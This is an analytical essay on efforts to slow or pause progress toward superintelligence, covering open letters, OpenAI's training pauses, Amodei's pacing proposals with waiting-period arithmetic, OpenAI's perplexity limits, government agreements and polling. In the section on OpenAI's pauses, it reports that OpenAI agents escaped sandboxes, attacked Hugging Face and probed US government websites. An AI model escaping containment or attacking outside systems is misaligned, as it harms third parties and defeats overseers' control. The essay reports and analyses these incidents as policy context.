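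Several of these restraints have already weakened. Crutzen broke the taboo on geoengineering papers, and supersonic airliners may return. Nuclear restraint could weaken too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes a race between technologies that help countries hide weapons programs and those that help others detect them. A ban on superintelligence would face the same pressure for as long as it lasted, while training costs kept falling.

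A ban's chance of holding depends on how long it must last. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting twenty years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five hundred. The historical record therefore gives little reason to think that people could prevent superintelligence forever. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that someone will build it by 2045 whatever people decide, because restraint on nuclear weapons and human cloning has already lasted longer than the time left until 2045.

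## Attempts to slow or limit AI so far

Campaigners have called for a halt to advanced AI since 2023, and in 2026 two leading companies briefly paused or delayed some of their own work. Nothing anyone has done so far is likely to delay superintelligence by more than a few weeks. This is a reason to expect work to continue for the next year or two, which supports a high e in the earlier formula. It is almost no evidence about h, the chance of success despite restraint, because nobody has yet tried restraint strong enough to test it.

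### Public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk. No laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched xAI that July.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to act on their own or to deceive anyone significantly. Trying to make them safe, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but governments could also have used a pause to write rules and train inspectors.

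In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies did. No government has enacted such a ban. The statement did not specify how officials could tell whether a company was developing superintelligence or just a better model.

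Anthropic made a vaguer appeal in June 2026, when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modeled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down.

The table compares the two petitions with the main steps and proposals of 2026. The delays in the last column are model estimates, discussed below.

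| Step | Who is bound | What it limits | For how long | Who enforces it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Nobody | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Nobody | No announced pause |
| Call for prohibition, 2025 | Nobody | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists and the public agree | Nobody | No ban |
| OpenAI's pauses, summer and September 2026 | OpenAI | Some training and testing | Until OpenAI is satisfied | OpenAI | Unknown |
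| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | Use of new models to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic | 2 to 5 weeks, if it lasts |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Leading AI companies | The same use | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency | 2 to 5 months, if enacted |
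| OpenAI's proposed limits | Laboratories that agree | How far AI may exceed people | Until safeguards are adequate | Nobody named | Impossible to estimate |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was also slowing down its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI gave both reasons on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

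Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also described the stronger safeguards under which OpenAI would release the model. By late November, Astra was among the best AI systems in the world. The summer's restraint changed how OpenAI released a dangerous model but did not stop the company from finishing it.

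OpenAI paused training a second time in late September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain them, despite the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack. Hours before the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again.

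OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough. Its figures on automated research show its agents monitoring training runs in October, so some training had either resumed within weeks or never fully stopped. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

The pauses show that a leading company can halt its most advanced work at very short notice. OpenAI also gave unusually concrete reasons. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned earlier that month that laboratories might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor.

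### Amodei's plan for pacing

Two weeks before OpenAI's second pause, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

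Anthropic committed only to the plan's first step. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and officials in Washington called it a hoax.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators based at Anthropic would either earn salaries similar to its engineers', paid by people invested in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. This criticism is persuasive against a voluntary scheme but weaker against a publicly funded legal requirement, which is closer to what Amodei proposed next.

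On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the leading AI companies, based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the model, and the government may block its release, training or internal use.
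3. Outside evaluators must have employee-like access.
4. Companies must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Models that pass certain capability thresholds may not go ahead in training or deployment unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Assessments and evaluators would mostly give the government information. The second and fifth principles would give it the power to refuse permission, and an agency that kept refusing could in theory prevent American companies from building superintelligence for as long as the law stood. How much the law restrained them would depend on who ran the agency. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the blocking power but expects the agency's decisions to be contested, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Lifland would rather cap the computing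 power that companies may spend on AI research.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Letting states exceed the federal minimum is important because a federal law that canceled stricter state laws could leave less restraint than before.

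None of this amounts to a plan for stopping. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company had floated a coordinated pause in June. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.)

### What Anthropic's steps would achieve

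Along with the proposals, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", and that no particular incident had prompted it (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

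The other main step was a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

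Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's modeling, which assumes that one pretraining run is held back while research and development continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

A six-week delay in pretraining can become a three-day delay in reaching dangerous capabilities because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, is only one part of AI development. While they wait, researchers can improve existing models with reinforcement learning, test new ideas on small models and use the idle chips for other experiments. The large run will then benefit from what they learn. If progress depends more on that one model than Lifland assumes, the delay could be closer to the full six weeks. If another company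 reaches the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay might not change the date at all.

The 14-day wait should matter more, because Anthropic would apply it to every important new model. If the company kept the wait in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

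A simple calculation shows why a wait has so little effect. Suppose that each new model lets researchers work g times as fast as the previous one did, and that they must wait w days before using it. During the wait they carry on at the old pace, so they get through work that would have taken only w/g days with the new model. Each new model therefore sets them back by

w × (1 − 1/g)

days. With a 60-day wait and models that each double the pace of research, the setback is 30 days per model, or 120 days after four models. If each model speeds up research by only 10 percent, a 60-day wait costs between five and six days. As Gould and Bostock point out, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

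The formula assumes that companies take longer than w days to produce each model. If they could produce one every month, a 60-day wait would slow them much more. It would allow at most six models a year in a chain where each model helps build the next, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. This is presumably why Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

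Even Amodei's proposed law would fall well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September, since Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing in line with their two results, a wait of about six months would produce a one-year delay. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, which by the same rough extrapolation would produce a delay of about a year and a half. Amodei would let the agency lengthen the wait substantially, so his law could in principle achieve such a delay.

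It would also need a definition that companies couldn't easily evade. Anthropic now decides for itself which models "advance the frontier", and a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements and counting none of them as an advance. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one solution. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. The rule would cover every version in a model family once any of them was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training during the wait, because banning that would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

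If the chance that superintelligence has arrived rises by 20 percentage points a year as some deadline approaches, a three-day delay lowers the chance that it arrives by the deadline by less than 0.2 points, a 126-day delay by about 7, and a two-year delay by about 40. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. The comparison reasonably describes the voluntary steps but is unfair to the proposed law, which could become much stricter.

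### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) summarizes the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

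Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, explicitly rejecting the idea that OpenAI must build it whatever happens. But most of the proposal is about what level of superintelligence should be allowed, which assumes that someone will build it.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, then

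perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50 percent has a perplexity of 2, so a lower score means better prediction. The score is precise and easy to calculate, but it is a strange way to compare AI with people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, though those models were nowhere near superintelligent. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics and programming without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more capable.

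As Constantin notes, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. It says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Without the missing details, the limits can't yet restrain anyone. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon".

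### Governments

President Trump has ruled out a slowdown. According to Condon, he agreed in September with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. The two countries are also setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It may build a little trust, but it doesn't let either country see what the other is training.

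None of the agreements and laws adopted so far would stop superintelligence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which would help people see what companies are doing but not limit what they do. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

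State laws are binding, but they mainly require companies to disclose information. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois will also require annual independent audits, but only from 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think it probably will, the audits will start too late to influence how companies build it.

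### What the public wants

Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI to slow down. In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Because the two surveys asked different questions, the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that support for a slowdown has fallen.

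The Future of Life Institute asked about prohibition in 2025 and reported that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is "proven safe and controllable", or should never be developed. This figure combines people who would accept superintelligence under strict conditions with people who would ban it forever. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, so it would be good for a pollster with no stake in the answer to repeat the survey.

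Public opinion has had little effect on federal policy so far. People who dislike how fast AI is developing may still vote on the cost of living. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes a federal law more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Public opinion may have had more influence on what executives say. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding a public backlash. Five days later, OpenAI published its proposal for keeping people in control.

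### Is stopping a choice?

One could conclude from these cases that building superintelligence is a choice. OpenAI stopped training its best models within hours of disclosing a problem, and Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident forcing it to. Both companies survived, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. In June, the U.S. government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, showing that it too can act quickly against an AI company.

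One could also conclude that stopping is nearly impossible. The heads of the two leading companies say that AI may escape human control, yet the most that either has announced is a pause of no fixed length or a six-week delay. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei says six weeks is a lot in this race, because the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than a year. OpenAI says that shared rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, which is the fear behind the argument from competition.

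The second conclusion is right about companies acting alone. A company with a lead of a few months can't delay for a year without losing it, so voluntary steps will probably stay about as small as they are now. But the conclusion goes too far as a claim about stopping in general. Amodei and Altman want to continue and think they can do so safely, so the small size of their voluntary steps doesn't show that stopping is impossible.

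These steps technically count as restraint, but they are so mild that they hardly change the overall chance of superintelligence. It is more useful to estimate the chance of much stronger restraint. The Swift Centre's forecasters put the chance that deliberate pacing will delay expert-level AI by a year or more at 19 percent, which seems reasonable given what companies and governments have done so far.

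Another accident could change that number quickly, since both of OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months and sees three ways to get one: campaigners could persuade the companies themselves, California's government, or the federal government, through Congress or the Trump administration. Jurkovic recommends trying the federal route only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.
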